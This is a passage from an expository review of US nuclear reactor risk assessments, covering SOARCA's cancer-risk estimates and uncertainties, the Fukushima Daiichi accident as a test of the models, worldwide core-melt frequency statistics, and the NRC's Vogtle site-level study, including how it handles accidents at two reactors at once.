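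To find the annual risk, the team multiplied each chance of a fatal cancer by the frequency of the accident. For the long-term blackout at Surry, this gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per reactor-year, roughly 1/3,000 of the NRC's safety objective. In notes to its results, the NRC advises caution with any risk below 10⁻⁷, which includes every risk calculated in SOARCA, because accidents outside the study could easily matter more.

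### How the dose assumption changes the cancer risk

The team also recalculated the cancer risk while ignoring low doses. One calculation left out doses below 6.2 millisieverts a year, roughly what the average American receives from natural background radiation and medical care. Another followed the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation specialists, and counted only doses above 50 millisieverts in a year or 100 in a lifetime. The table gives the annual risk of a fatal cancer for an average person within 10 miles.

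| Unmitigated accident | Linear no-threshold | Ignoring doses below 6.2 mSv a year | Health Physics Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, long-term blackout | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Peach Bottom, short-term blackout, pump not started | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Surry, long-term blackout | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Surry, short-term blackout with burst tube | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
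| Surry, two-valve failure | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1 × 10⁻¹² |

The effect is so large because most of the calculated cancers come from doses people receive after returning home. In the long-term blackout at Peach Bottom, residents within 10 miles leave before the release begins, and 99 percent of their risk comes from living on lightly contaminated land after they return. Pennsylvania lets people return when they would receive less than 5 millisieverts a year. A cutoff of 6.2 millisieverts a year is just above that limit, so it excludes nearly all of these doses. Virginia allows a higher dose, which the team modeled as 40 millisieverts over five years, so at Surry some of the doses exceed the 6.2 cutoff but not the Health Physics Society's.

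The authorities could therefore reduce the number of cancers by keeping people away longer, but SOARCA did not estimate the cost of doing so. Jacquelyn Yanch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the reviewers, wanted the report to discuss this tradeoff because the effects of such low doses were very uncertain. According to notes from the review, another reviewer, the emergency planner Roger Kowieski, thought her material on dose limits did not belong in the report.

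### The uncertainty analyses

The 2012 report gave single best estimates, along with tests that changed one or a few assumptions at a time. Several reviewers had wanted to examine how the team would handle uncertainty more fully, but after discussing this with the team, they treated it as outside their task. Sandia later ran MELCOR and MACCS hundreds of times with inputs drawn from probability distributions, first for the long-term blackout at Peach Bottom.

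If that accident occurred, the average cancer risk within 10 miles was about 17 in 100,000, roughly twice the original estimate. Much of the variation depended on whether a relief valve stuck open and how fast particles settled from the plume. About 87 percent of the runs produced no early deaths, and the rest gave a very small risk of them. "Essentially zero" therefore still fairly described the average, but not every plausible version of the accident.

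Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists raised this issue at a meeting with the NRC's commissioners in January 2014. According to a letter the NRC sent him the following month, he told them that the staff had "trumpeted the fact that there were zero acute fatalities" in SOARCA. He was arguing that a separate staff study of used fuel needed an uncertainty analysis before it could support a decision. The Peach Bottom results support his general point, even though the early-death risk they showed was small.

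Sandia also analyzed the short-term blackout at Surry, in which burst steam generator tubes led to the larger releases. At Sequoyah, the plant with an ice-filled containment, the main concern was that burning hydrogen would break the containment early. This happened in only a small share of the runs, and the behavior of safety valves strongly affected the outcome. The NRC published a summary of all three analyses in 2022. The analyses supported the finding of low individual risk for these accidents. But they did not vary how often the accidents would happen or estimate how often operators would stop them, so they could not settle the dispute over emergency equipment.

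### Would the emergency equipment work?

In the mitigated cases, operators prevented core damage in every accident except the short-term blackout at Surry and the version of that blackout in which a tube bursts. The NRC's web page on the project, *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA)*, lists as a main finding that plants already have the means to halt an accident, delay it or limit its harm.

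The NRC had required this equipment for large fires and explosions, such as those an aircraft attack might cause. By December 2008 its inspectors had checked that owners had the equipment, procedures and training. Surry kept its portable equipment and fire truck in a one-story garage. Peach Bottom kept some of its equipment in an open bay of a water treatment building and some outside under a tarp. SOARCA assumed that all of this equipment would still work, and that operators could use it, after an earthquake that had disabled the grid connection and the diesel generators.

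This is the problem of common-cause failure again, since a single earthquake could damage both the installed and the portable pumps and block the route between them. The team allowed for some of this by raising the Surry staff's estimate of the time needed to move and connect a pump from two hours to eight for the stronger earthquake. By then the core would have melted through the reactor vessel, so operators could use the pump only to spray water into the containment. With a two-hour delay, they might have prevented core damage. The result therefore depended heavily on how passable the site would be, which the seismic studies of the two plants did not describe.

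The team did not carry out a human reliability analysis, the standard way to put probabilities on human error, so it had no estimate of how often operators would succeed. Instead it talked through each accident with plant staff, walked through the plants with them, and used a control room simulator for the two-valve failure. These exercises are good evidence that the staff knew what to do and roughly how long it would take, but weak evidence of how often people would succeed in a damaged plant after a major earthquake.

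The team also assumed that only one reactor had an accident and that half the operators on site could work on it. Each plant has two reactors, and an earthquake would shake both. The rule required equipment for each site, not for each reactor, although Peach Bottom had voluntarily arranged for a second set.

The team paid even less attention to flooding. It modeled blackouts as the result of earthquakes because it expected an earthquake to disable equipment sooner than a fire or flood would. That expectation was reasonable for the installed systems, but a flood might do more damage than an earthquake to portable pumps stored at ground level.

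The NRC staff mainly answered that it had published both cases without assigning a probability to either. This is a good defense of the cancer risk figures, since the unmitigated results do not depend on the new equipment. It is a weaker defense of the claim that the equipment makes accidents much less likely, because SOARCA offers no basis for judging how often operators would use it successfully. If they failed one time in ten, the frequency of core damage from the long-term blackout at Peach Bottom would fall from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁷. If they failed nine times in ten, it would fall only to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

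Even the unmitigated cases assumed some successful action. The team ended nearly every release after 48 hours, because it expected help from outside the site to arrive within 24 hours and be working within 48. In the long-term blackout at Surry, the containment did not fail until 45 hours, so the team extended the limit to 72 hours. In the mitigated short-term blackout at Surry, the containment failed at 66 hours in the MELCOR calculation. The NRC still listed the result as "No Containment Failure", reasoning that outside equipment would prevent the failure.

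After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, an NRC task force recommended protecting the portable equipment from earthquakes and floods and providing enough of it for several reactors at once. The agency ordered owners to do both in March 2012, eight months before it published SOARCA's final report. The order made the mitigated cases more plausible for the future, but it also suggests that the critics had been right about the equipment SOARCA examined.

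### Average risk or total deaths?

SOARCA gave the chance that an average person living within a certain distance of the plant would die of cancer, whereas the 1982 table had given total cancer deaths. The team calculated this chance by dividing predicted deaths by the number of people living within that distance, so multiplying it by that population gives the total.

The table does this for the worst short-term blackout at Peach Bottom and for SST1, which the team ran through the same modern model for comparison. The populations are rounded from the 2010 census, which differs slightly from SOARCA's population data.

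| Distance from Peach Bottom | People | SOARCA: average chance of a cancer death | SOARCA: total deaths | SST1: average chance | SST1: total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 miles | 46,500 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 10 | 33 in 10,000 | 150 |
| Within 50 miles | 5.5 million | 1.9 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 4.6 in 10,000 | 2,500 |

Going from 10 to 50 miles slightly lowers the average risk but multiplies the total by about 100, because so many more people live in the larger circle. It also reduces the difference from the 1982 results. SST1 would cause about 16 times as many cancer deaths as the SOARCA accident within 10 miles, but only about 2.4 times as many within 50 miles. According to the NRC, this is partly because the particles in SOARCA settle more slowly and travel farther, leaving large areas contaminated lightly enough for people to live there.

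A dose threshold has the opposite effect. Ignoring doses below 6.2 millisieverts a year cuts the risk within 10 miles by a factor of about 15, which reduces the ten deaths to fewer than one. If the 50-mile total fell in the same proportion, the 1,000 deaths would become about 70. The average risk within 10 miles is not enough to tell whether the accident would cause one cancer death or a thousand.

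The NRC said it made this choice partly because people can compare an individual risk with the ordinary risk of cancer and with the agency's safety objectives. It also said the extra deaths would be too few to detect. At the national rate, ordinary cancers kill about 11,000 people a year in the 50-mile circle, so another 1,000 deaths spread over decades would not stand out. The NRC cited a World Health Organization estimate that Chernobyl would cause 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe, probably too few to show up in national statistics. The Chernobyl estimate also shows that a total can be informative even when nobody can identify the victims.

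The NRC's most serious argument for reporting an average instead of a total came from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which considers it unreasonable to predict cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses to large populations. The effects of such doses are uncertain, but SOARCA's average comes from the same calculation, and dividing the total of 1,000 deaths by 5.5 million does not make the result more reliable. The commission's advice is therefore not a reason to prefer the average. It is a reason to show how much of the result comes from very low doses, which the NRC partly did with its alternative thresholds.

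The NRC also continued to use collective doses when it weighed the cost of new rules, as it had for station blackouts. The international commission accepts this use because it compares safety options and does not forecast deaths. Still, it is awkward that the NRC considers collective doses good enough to decide what safety is worth but did not publish them as estimated deaths.

The comparison with the safety objective is also less reassuring than it looks, because even SST1, the accident behind the 1982 controversy, would meet the objective by a wide margin. In SOARCA's model, SST1 gives people within 10 miles of Surry a one in 100 chance of a fatal cancer. At the frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year that the NRC assigned to it in 1982, the annual risk is 10⁻⁷, one-twentieth of the objective.

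In a 2022 response to the NRC's plans for licensing new reactors, *Comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53 Preliminary Proposed Rule Language*, Lyman also criticized the objectives as "crude and archaic metrics of health risk" that overlook radiation's disproportionate effects on disadvantaged groups. SOARCA's averages similarly do not show who bears more than the average risk.

He has also defended the linear no-threshold model, which produces SOARCA's higher cancer figures. In *UCS Perspectives on the Regulatory Application of LNT and ALARA* (2025), he noted that in 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the model, and wrote that he knew of no credible later study that would undermine that decision. SOARCA had also used the model as its main case, because it matched the NRC's regulatory approach and earlier studies.

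The choice of measure also affects decisions about evacuation. When the team extended the evacuation zone at Peach Bottom from 10 to 20 miles for the worst short-term blackout, traffic slowed and the average cancer risk within 10 miles roughly tripled. But the average for everyone within 20 miles, including those close to the plant, fell to about a third, so total deaths in that area would fall by the same proportion. The NRC wrote that its analysis showed the harm of delaying the people closest to the plant, but dismissed the larger benefit as within the bounds of its modeling assumptions. It had some reason for caution, because the 20-mile case left out people farther away who might choose to leave and add to the traffic, but the same model produced both results.

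## Fukushima Daiichi as a test of the estimates

SOARCA's outside reviewers had nearly finished their work in March 2011 when three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The accident was the closest test the US estimates had yet had. All three reactors were boiling water reactors with Mark I containments, like those at Peach Bottom, and they melted down during a station blackout, the kind of accident SOARCA had modeled at Peach Bottom.

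### The accident

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on the afternoon of 11 March. Units 1, 2 and 3 shut down automatically, and Units 4, 5 and 6 were already down for maintenance. The earthquake cut off grid power, but the diesel generators started. About 40 minutes later a tsunami more than 14 meters high flooded the site. According to the NRC, it was about 8 meters higher than the plant's protection allowed for. Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current, and Units 1 and 2 also lost the direct current from their batteries. Units 1 and 2 went without alternating current for about nine days, and Unit 3 for about two weeks.

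Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once. Pumps driven by steam from the reactors kept the cores covered for about 70 hours at Unit 2 and 36 hours at Unit 3. When these pumps stopped, operators tried to inject water with fire engines, but pressure in the reactors was often too high. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the Unit 1 building on 12 March and the Unit 3 building on 14 March. The next morning an explosion wrecked the building of Unit 4, whose reactor contained no fuel.

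### Timing, hydrogen and containment

Sandia reconstructed the accidents by adapting SOARCA's MELCOR model of Peach Bottom. *Fukushima Daiichi Accident Study* (Gauntt, Kalinich and colleagues, 2012) describes the first version. *Sandia National Laboratories' Contribution to the OECD/NEA BSAF Phase II Project* (Andrews, Faucett and colleagues) describes a later one, which Sandia built for an international comparison involving fourteen organizations from eleven countries. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published the results of the comparison in *Benchmark Study of the Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plant* (2021).

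The table compares two of SOARCA's unmitigated blackouts at Peach Bottom with Sandia's later reconstruction. Times are in hours after the accident began.

| Accident | Cooling stops | Fuel damage begins | Reactor vessel fails | Release to the environment begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOARCA, short-term blackout, pump not started | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| SOARCA, long-term blackout | 5 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
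| Fukushima Unit 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Fukushima Unit 3 | 36 | 42 | 58 | 42 |
| Fukushima Unit 2 | 70 | 77 | 83 (small hole) | 80 |

Once cooling stopped, fuel damage followed within one to four hours in SOARCA and within about two to seven hours at Fukushima. The longer delays at Units 2 and 3 make sense, because their decay heat had been falling for more than a day. But the Fukushima times are also MELCOR results, so this is only partly an independent check. Andrews and colleagues adjusted unknown inputs until the model matched the plant's pressure records and the known fallout. They set by hand when a steam pipe broke, when parts of the core collapsed and when the explosions happened. They say a straightforward prediction would not have fitted so well. Other teams' estimates of when Unit 3's vessel failed range from 43 to 73 hours.

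SOARCA underestimated how long the steam-driven pump could run. In its long-term blackout scenario, the pump overfills the reactor and stops after about five hours. Unit 2's pump probably overfilled the reactor too, yet it ran for almost three days. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, water entering the turbine seems to have slowed the pump enough to regulate the flow, though analysts do not fully understand how.

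The containments also leaked differently. In SOARCA, most of the hydrogen escaped into the building after molten fuel melted through the containment's steel shell. The NRC thought that rising pressure at Fukushima had probably stretched the bolts on the containment lid and let hydrogen out through the gap. At Units 2 and 3, running the pumps for a long time had heated the water in the containment pool, which added to the pressure. SOARCA's model included a leak at the lid, but the long-term blackout was the only scenario in which the pressure rose enough to open it before the shell failed, and the shell failed shortly afterwards.

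SOARCA predicted that hydrogen would burn in the reactor building, blow out wall panels and doors and, in the short-term blackout, destroy the roof, but the explosions at Fukushima were much larger. SOARCA could not have predicted the explosion at Unit 4, because it modeled one reactor at a time. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), concluded that 20 to 35 percent of the gas vented from Unit 3 had flowed into Unit 4 through connected ventilation pipes.

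The meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi have not fully settled whether molten fuel breaches the steel containment shell, the question that divided the experts in NUREG-1150. In 2012 the NRC reported that a breach was not thought to have occurred in any of the three units. Because photographs showed water draining out below the containment, Andrews and colleagues later assumed that the fuel in Unit 1 had eroded through concrete and reached the steel after about 50 hours.

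In most of the computer programs' simulations, molten fuel was still eroding the concrete under Unit 1 three weeks after the earthquake. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency called this unrealistic because inspections had found the concrete support under the reactor mostly intact. Robots have since found concrete missing from the base of that support, with the reinforcing bars exposed, so the programs may have been less wrong about Unit 1 than they seemed in 2021.

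### How much escaped

The table gives releases as shares of the radioactivity in the core. The Fukushima figures are the ranges that the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimated for the three reactors together.

| Estimate | Iodine | Cesium |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, most likely core melt at Peach Bottom | 10% | 10% |
| 1982 siting study, worst standard release (SST1) | 45% | 67% |
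| SOARCA, blackouts at Peach Bottom | up to 12% | about 2% or less |
| Fukushima | 2 to 8% | 1 to 3% |

SOARCA's estimates were much closer to the releases at Fukushima Daiichi than those of the older studies, and SST1 overstated the cesium release more than twentyfold. But SST1 was meant as a worst case, so three smaller releases do not show that a release that large is impossible.

The average for three reactors may also hide a larger release from one of them. Researchers in Japan and at GRS, a German nuclear safety institute, used radiation measurements to estimate total cesium-137 releases of 14.5 and 13.1 petabecquerels, respectively (a petabecquerel is 10¹⁵ becquerels). The two estimates are not fully independent, because GRS used the Japanese results for periods when the wind blew out to sea. In a rough division based on when each reactor failed, GRS assigned 10.7 of its 13.1 petabecquerels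 to Unit 2. Unit 2's core held about 250 petabecquerels, so it would have released about 4 percent, twice SOARCA's highest figure for cesium.

Teams that modeled the reactors themselves disagreed far more. Their totals for all three reactors ranged from 5.5 to 43.2 petabecquerels, and their estimates for Unit 3 alone ranged from 0.2 to 43.1. Sandia's total was 25.7, nearly twice the Japanese estimate. These teams already knew what had happened at the plant, so a forecast for a future accident should be at least as uncertain.

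Sandia's first reconstruction of the accident shows how much a result can depend on one input. Gauntt and colleagues calculated that Unit 2's core had stayed largely intact, but suspected that they had assumed too much seawater reached it. TEPCO later supported their suspicion when it looked inside the reactors using muons, particles from cosmic rays that pass through thick walls, and found little fuel left in any of the three cores.

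The accident also undermined SOARCA's assumption that most releases would end within 48 hours. Workers at Fukushima could not flood the reactor buildings, which the NRC had assumed would be possible with outside help, and substantial releases continued. According to the GRS breakdown by unit, about four-fifths of the cesium came from Unit 2, where the fuel was not damaged until the fourth day.

### Harm to people and land

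Radiation caused no early deaths at Fukushima. SOARCA had predicted essentially none, but this is weak evidence for SOARCA in particular, since the Reactor Safety Study also predicted that most core melts would cause no early deaths. The wind helped by carrying most of the radioactivity over the Pacific.

The cancer estimates are even harder to test. The UN committee does not expect a discernible increase in cancer among residents. About 78,000 people lived within 20 kilometers of the plant. If they faced the highest risk SOARCA calculated for people near Peach Bottom, 2 in 10,000, about 16 of them would eventually die of cancers caused by the accident. That is too few to detect among the many thousands who would die of other cancers.

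Most of the deaths linked to the accident followed the evacuation. About 50 hospital and nursing home patients died during or soon after it. Authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships of displacement and disrupted care, although this total includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami. The US studies did not count such deaths. MACCS includes the expense of evacuation and the doses it prevents, but not the deaths that moving frail patients can cause.

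More than 150,000 people left their homes, and roughly 300 square kilometers remained closed more than a decade later. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. MACCS can estimate much of this, but it leaves out the cost of dealing with the wrecked reactors, which was about 8 trillion yen of the total. SOARCA reported neither land contamination nor cost, so its published results cover very little of the kind of harm Fukushima caused.

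### Core melts per reactor-year

By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, according to International Atomic Energy Agency statistics. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of core melts was

λ = 14,500 / 20,000 ≈ 0.73.

There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, involving five reactors. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of three or more is

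1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.037,

or about one in 27. At the study's upper bound, a rate six times higher, it is about 80 percent. The record therefore suggests that the central estimate was too low for the world as a whole, but it fits comfortably within the study's stated uncertainty.

The probability depends on what counts as one event. Treating the five reactors as five independent accidents gives about one in 1,100, but they were plainly not independent, since one tsunami disabled three of them. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, cites a wider count of about 20 core melts in military and commercial reactors since the early 1950s.

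The comparison also depends on its timing, because the record looks worst just after an accident. Just before Fukushima there had been two accidents, and the chance of at least two was about 16 percent. Since Fukushima, the world total has passed 20,000 reactor-years without another core melt, which raises the chance of three or more accidents to about 8 percent.

The larger difficulty is that the Reactor Safety Study analyzed two American plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. Neither faces a tsunami hazard like Fukushima's, and Chernobyl had a completely different reactor. For US reactors alone, a rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years gives 0.18 expected core melts over the roughly 3,600 reactor-years to 2011, and a 16 percent chance of at least one. With about 5,000 reactor-years by 2026, the chance is 22 percent. Three Mile Island was the only US core melt, leaving aside the small sodium-cooled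 Fermi reactor. The US record is consistent with one in 20,000, but also with any rate from about one in 900 to one in 200,000. The precursor study had tried to reduce this uncertainty by counting near misses.

Most published estimates based on the worldwide reactor record are higher than the 1975 figure. Rose and Sweeting (2016) calculated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency had no public list of accidents, so they relied on lists from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. They warned that more than one core melt could happen within a decade. None did, but this does not refute their estimate, because at that rate about 400 reactors would have had roughly a one in three chance of running for ten years without a core melt.

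Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, went further and concluded that the record rules out the industry's risk assessments with very high confidence, even if safety varied over time and between regions. This is more convincing for recent assessments than for the Reactor Safety Study, because many recent ones give much lower frequencies. If core melts happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more by 2011 would have been about one in 2,200. Still, a low estimate for a new plant could be right even if older plants were much more dangerous. Raju also argues from the debate over nuclear liability that the industry does not believe its own figures. That inference is weaker, since a company might want protection from a ruinous claim even if it thought an accident was very unlikely.

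Some evidence suggests that safety has improved. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* describes an analysis of nuclear events that each cost more than $20 million. Their frequency fell substantially after Chernobyl and then stayed roughly constant. An average over the whole history of nuclear power may therefore overstate the current risk, although most of these events were far less serious than a core melt.

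### The missing accidents

The Reactor Safety Study had dismissed floods because designers had allowed for them. Fukushima's designers had also allowed for a tsunami, but one much smaller than the tsunami that struck in 2011. In 2008 TEPCO's analysts calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 meters, but the company did not raise its defenses in time. A risk assessment based on the original design height would have missed the danger, even if it had modeled the pumps carefully.

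The accident at one reactor also hindered the response at another. Workers had just finished connecting a mobile power supply to a pump at Unit 2 when Unit 1 exploded. Debris damaged the cables and the power supply vehicle, undoing their work. The NRC later examined accidents affecting several reactors at once in its study of the Vogtle plant. The 1988 blackout rule had also not prepared US plants for a loss of power as long as the one at Fukushima.

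In March 2012 the NRC issued three orders, one of which required every plant to be able to keep its reactors and used fuel cool indefinitely after losing all AC power. Owners had to plan to use installed equipment first, then portable equipment, and finally supplies from off site. The industry set up depots in Memphis and Phoenix to deliver pumps and generators within about a day, which made SOARCA's assumption about outside help somewhat more realistic.

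Another order required reliable containment vents at boiling water reactors with Mark I or similar Mark II containments, and in 2013 the NRC strengthened it to require vents that would work after a core had melted. The remaining order required better water-level gauges in used fuel pools. The agency also told owners to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards using current methods.

NRC staff wanted filters on the vents as well. Their cost-benefit calculation did not support this, partly because the estimated frequency of a core melt was so low. They instead argued for filters as defense in depth. The commissioners declined to order them in 2013 and abandoned the idea in 2015.

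In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to turn the main requirements for portable equipment into a permanent rule. They removed a provision drafted by the staff that would have required owners to protect this equipment against the recalculated floods and earthquakes that exceeded their plants' original design. The majority preferred to deal with those hazards plant by plant.

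## The Vogtle study, 2011 to 2026

In September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident, the NRC's commissioners ordered the agency's first full Level 3 risk assessment since NUREG-1150. It was to cover every reactor and all the used fuel at one site, and the Vogtle plant in Georgia was later chosen. The staff had expected a study of this kind to take three years, but the last technical drafts came out in September 2025, 14 years after the order.

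### Why the NRC wanted another study

The NRC staff first proposed a new Level 3 risk assessment in February 2010, a year before Fukushima. Borchardt (2011) gave the commissioners the reasons in *Options for Proceeding with Future Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Activities*. Plants had new equipment and procedures, analysts understood melting cores better, and no NRC study had assessed accidents at several reactors and in used fuel together. The staff had also used results from NUREG-1150 to justify substituting the core damage and large early release benchmarks for the health objectives, and a new study could check whether the substitution was still justified.

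Borchardt, the agency's senior staff official, nevertheless recommended two years of research on missing methods before starting. A full study would take scarce analysts from other work. Moving one person and $400,000 out of reactor licensing, for example, would cut licensing actions by about 25 a year. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted to start at once and spread the work over a longer period. Bradley (2011), speaking for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted to do Level 1 first and thought the other two levels could wait for lessons from Japan. The risk consultant Karl Fleming (2011) saw merit in the committee's approach if the NRC had enough resources. The commissioners chose a modified version of the immediate start.

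### A volunteer plant

The NRC asked the Nuclear Energy Institute to help find a volunteer, and Southern Nuclear offered Vogtle Units 1 and 2, a pair of nearly identical pressurized water reactors. In considering how to choose a site, the staff had looked mainly at how much good information each could supply, since that would affect the cost. A willing owner with good records made the work easier, but Vogtle is not necessarily typical of US plants.

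NRC staff led the study and wrote most of it, whereas Sandia had led NUREG-1150. According to the NRC's *Full-Scope Site Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (2013), the team used Sandia's consequence code and a program from Idaho National Laboratory that calculates accident frequencies. Idaho analysts also helped write some volumes, including the fire volume by Knudsen, Sancaktar and colleagues (2023). Southern Nuclear supplied its own risk assessment, which the NRC changed to fit the agency's methods.

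The study covers both reactors, their two connected fuel pools and the dry casks that hold older fuel. It includes accidents that start while a reactor is running, at low power or shut down. For a running reactor, the team analyzed equipment failures, floods inside the plant, fires, earthquakes and high winds. For a shut-down reactor, the team analyzed only internal events, because it lacked established methods for the other hazards and the resources to develop them. Like the earlier studies, the Vogtle study leaves out sabotage.

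### Results for one reactor

The team modeled the plant as it was in 2012. It then estimated the effect of later changes, including better pump seals and the portable equipment required after Fukushima (FLEX). The table gives the results for one running reactor, in accidents per million years of operation, from *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project, Volume 4* (Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues, 2023).

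| | Plant as of 2012 | With later equipment | NRC benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage: internal events and floods | 65 | 27 | |
| Core damage: fires | 61 | 53 | |
| Core damage: earthquakes | 11 | 8.5 | |
| Core damage: high winds | 14 | 4.8 | |
| Core damage: total | 150 | 93 | 100 |
| Large early release | 1.9 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Large release at any time | 110 | 67 | none |

The 2012 plant exceeded the core damage benchmark by 50%. Yet the average risk of a fatal cancer within 10 miles was 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, about a thirtieth of the health objective, and the risk of early death was less than one in a trillion. At Vogtle, the core damage benchmark is therefore much stricter than the health objective. This is reassuring about the NRC's use of the benchmark in place of the objective, but the result comes from a single site.

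Early deaths are rare in the model because only about 1 percent of core damage accidents cause a large early release. In most of the others, the containment fails later, after people have had time to leave. The team followed each accident for seven days and gave almost no credit for repairs after the fuel had melted through the reactor vessel. Stopping the calculation at two days, as SOARCA usually did, would cut the calculated cancer risk for the updated plant from 1/50 of the objective to about 1/150. The cutoff therefore affects the calculated risk more than all the new equipment does. Fuel damage at Fukushima's Unit 2 began on the fourth day, which is a good reason to use the longer period, though assuming a week without successful repairs is pessimistic.

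The four unmitigated accidents that SOARCA modeled at Surry have a combined cancer risk of about 10⁻⁹ a year, roughly 1/65 of the figure for Vogtle in 2012. The plants and cutoffs differ, but part of the gap arises because the Vogtle team counted all the accidents it could find instead of a selected few.

### How much the portable equipment helps

Unlike SOARCA's analysts, the Vogtle team estimated how often operators would succeed with portable equipment, but it chose the numbers by expert judgment. It assumed that after a station blackout caused by an internal event, the portable equipment and a backup method of running the steam-driven pump would both fail 9 percent of the time. It raised this to 25 percent for high winds and 50 percent for fires and all but the strongest earthquakes. It used a single figure for those earthquakes to avoid "the impression of unwarranted accuracy".

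The team also tested what would happen if the equipment never failed. Core damage from fires would fall by 18 percent instead of 13, so a better estimate of the equipment's reliability would hardly change that result. Core damage from earthquakes would fall by 45 percent instead of 21, so that result depends much more on the judgment.

The uncertainty ranges deserve less trust. For fires, earthquakes and winds, the top of the 90 percent range was only about 4 to 14 times the bottom. The ratio was 19 in NUREG-1150 even for internal events at Surry. Sancaktar and colleagues call their ranges tight and suspect that combining so many inputs hides the effect of the most uncertain ones.

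### Compared with NUREG-1150

The Vogtle study estimated 65 core damage accidents per million years from internal events. This is close to NUREG-1150's means of 40 for Surry and 57 for Sequoyah, and far below its mean of 340 for Zion. Fires added 61 at Vogtle and 11 at Surry. Earthquakes added 11 at Vogtle and either 25 or 120 at Surry, depending on whose estimates of ground shaking the analysts used.

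These differences are weak evidence of whether reactors became safer after 1990. NUREG-1150 did not cover Vogtle, so the comparison mixes differences between the plants with differences in method.

### When two reactors melt down together

Suppose two identical reactors each have 10 core damage accidents per 100,000 years. Five come from faults inside the unit and five from grid failures, which affect both units at once about every 100 years. Adding the two rates gives the expected number of damaged cores, 20 per 100,000 years, but the number of accidents depends on whether the reactors fail together.

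A grid failure damages a given core 0.5 percent of the time. If the units' backup generators fail independently, a grid failure damages both cores about once in 4 million years (0.01 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year). But if one defect always disables the generators at both units, every grid accident damages both cores, which happens once in 20,000 years. The frequency of accidents at the site is then

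F(site) = F₁ + F₂ − F(both) = 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 per 100,000 years,

and a third of those accidents involve both reactors.

Adding the harm from each release may also give the wrong total. In MACCS, early deaths rise so steeply with dose that two releases could together kill 50 of 100 neighbors, even if each alone would kill only 2. Cancer deaths are easier to add because they rise roughly in proportion to dose.

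Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, explain how the team estimated double accidents. It took each important combination of failures that could damage Unit 1 and calculated

F(both) = F₁ × r × (c + p − c × p).

Here F₁ is the frequency of that combination at Unit 1, and r is the fraction of starting events affecting Unit 1 that also affect Unit 2. The coupling factor c is the chance that the same failures also occur at Unit 2, and p is the chance that the starting event damages Unit 2's core anyway. For the grid failures in the example, F₁ is 5 per 100,000 years, r is 1 and p is 0.005. If c is 0.2, both cores are damaged about once in 100,000 years. Halving c would roughly halve that frequency.

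Few records exist of failures shared between units, so the team assigned c by judgment. It used 0.2 for most common-cause failures and 1 for certain others, such as a single earthquake-induced failure that would damage a core. It meant these values to be pessimistic.

The result was 13 double accidents per million years, about a tenth of the 125 core damage accidents that Cooper and Kuritzky give for one unit (the 2023 draft gave 150). The site would therefore have 125 + 125 − 13 = 237 accidents per million years, and about one in 18 would involve both reactors. Adding the two units' accident counts overstates the total by only 5 percent, but it does not show which hazards threaten both reactors. Earthquakes cause less than a tenth of the core damage at one unit but 53 percent of the double accidents.

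The overlap is small partly because Vogtle's two units share little besides switchyards, an alternate power source and some emergency water. It could be much larger at plants that share more equipment.

### Reactors and fuel pools in one accident

The team analyzed a single example of an accident that also involves the fuel pools. In a companion paper, Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe an earthquake with a peak acceleration of 1.1 to 1.5 times gravity that cuts off power, cracks the pool liners and makes water slosh out. Operators have about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and 22 hours to start spraying water into the containments, and both jobs need the same portable pump, water and people. Operators could wait days to attend to the pools after a weaker earthquake, but nobody could reach the pools after the strongest ones.

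Releases from both reactors and the pools would occur about once in 32 million years. In the worst version, people within 50 miles would receive a total dose of 2.4 million person-rem, or about 1,200 cancer deaths at 0.05 deaths per sievert (100 rem). The pools account for more than two-thirds of that dose. The team had not run MACCS for the combined accident, so it added the separate results for the reactors and pools.

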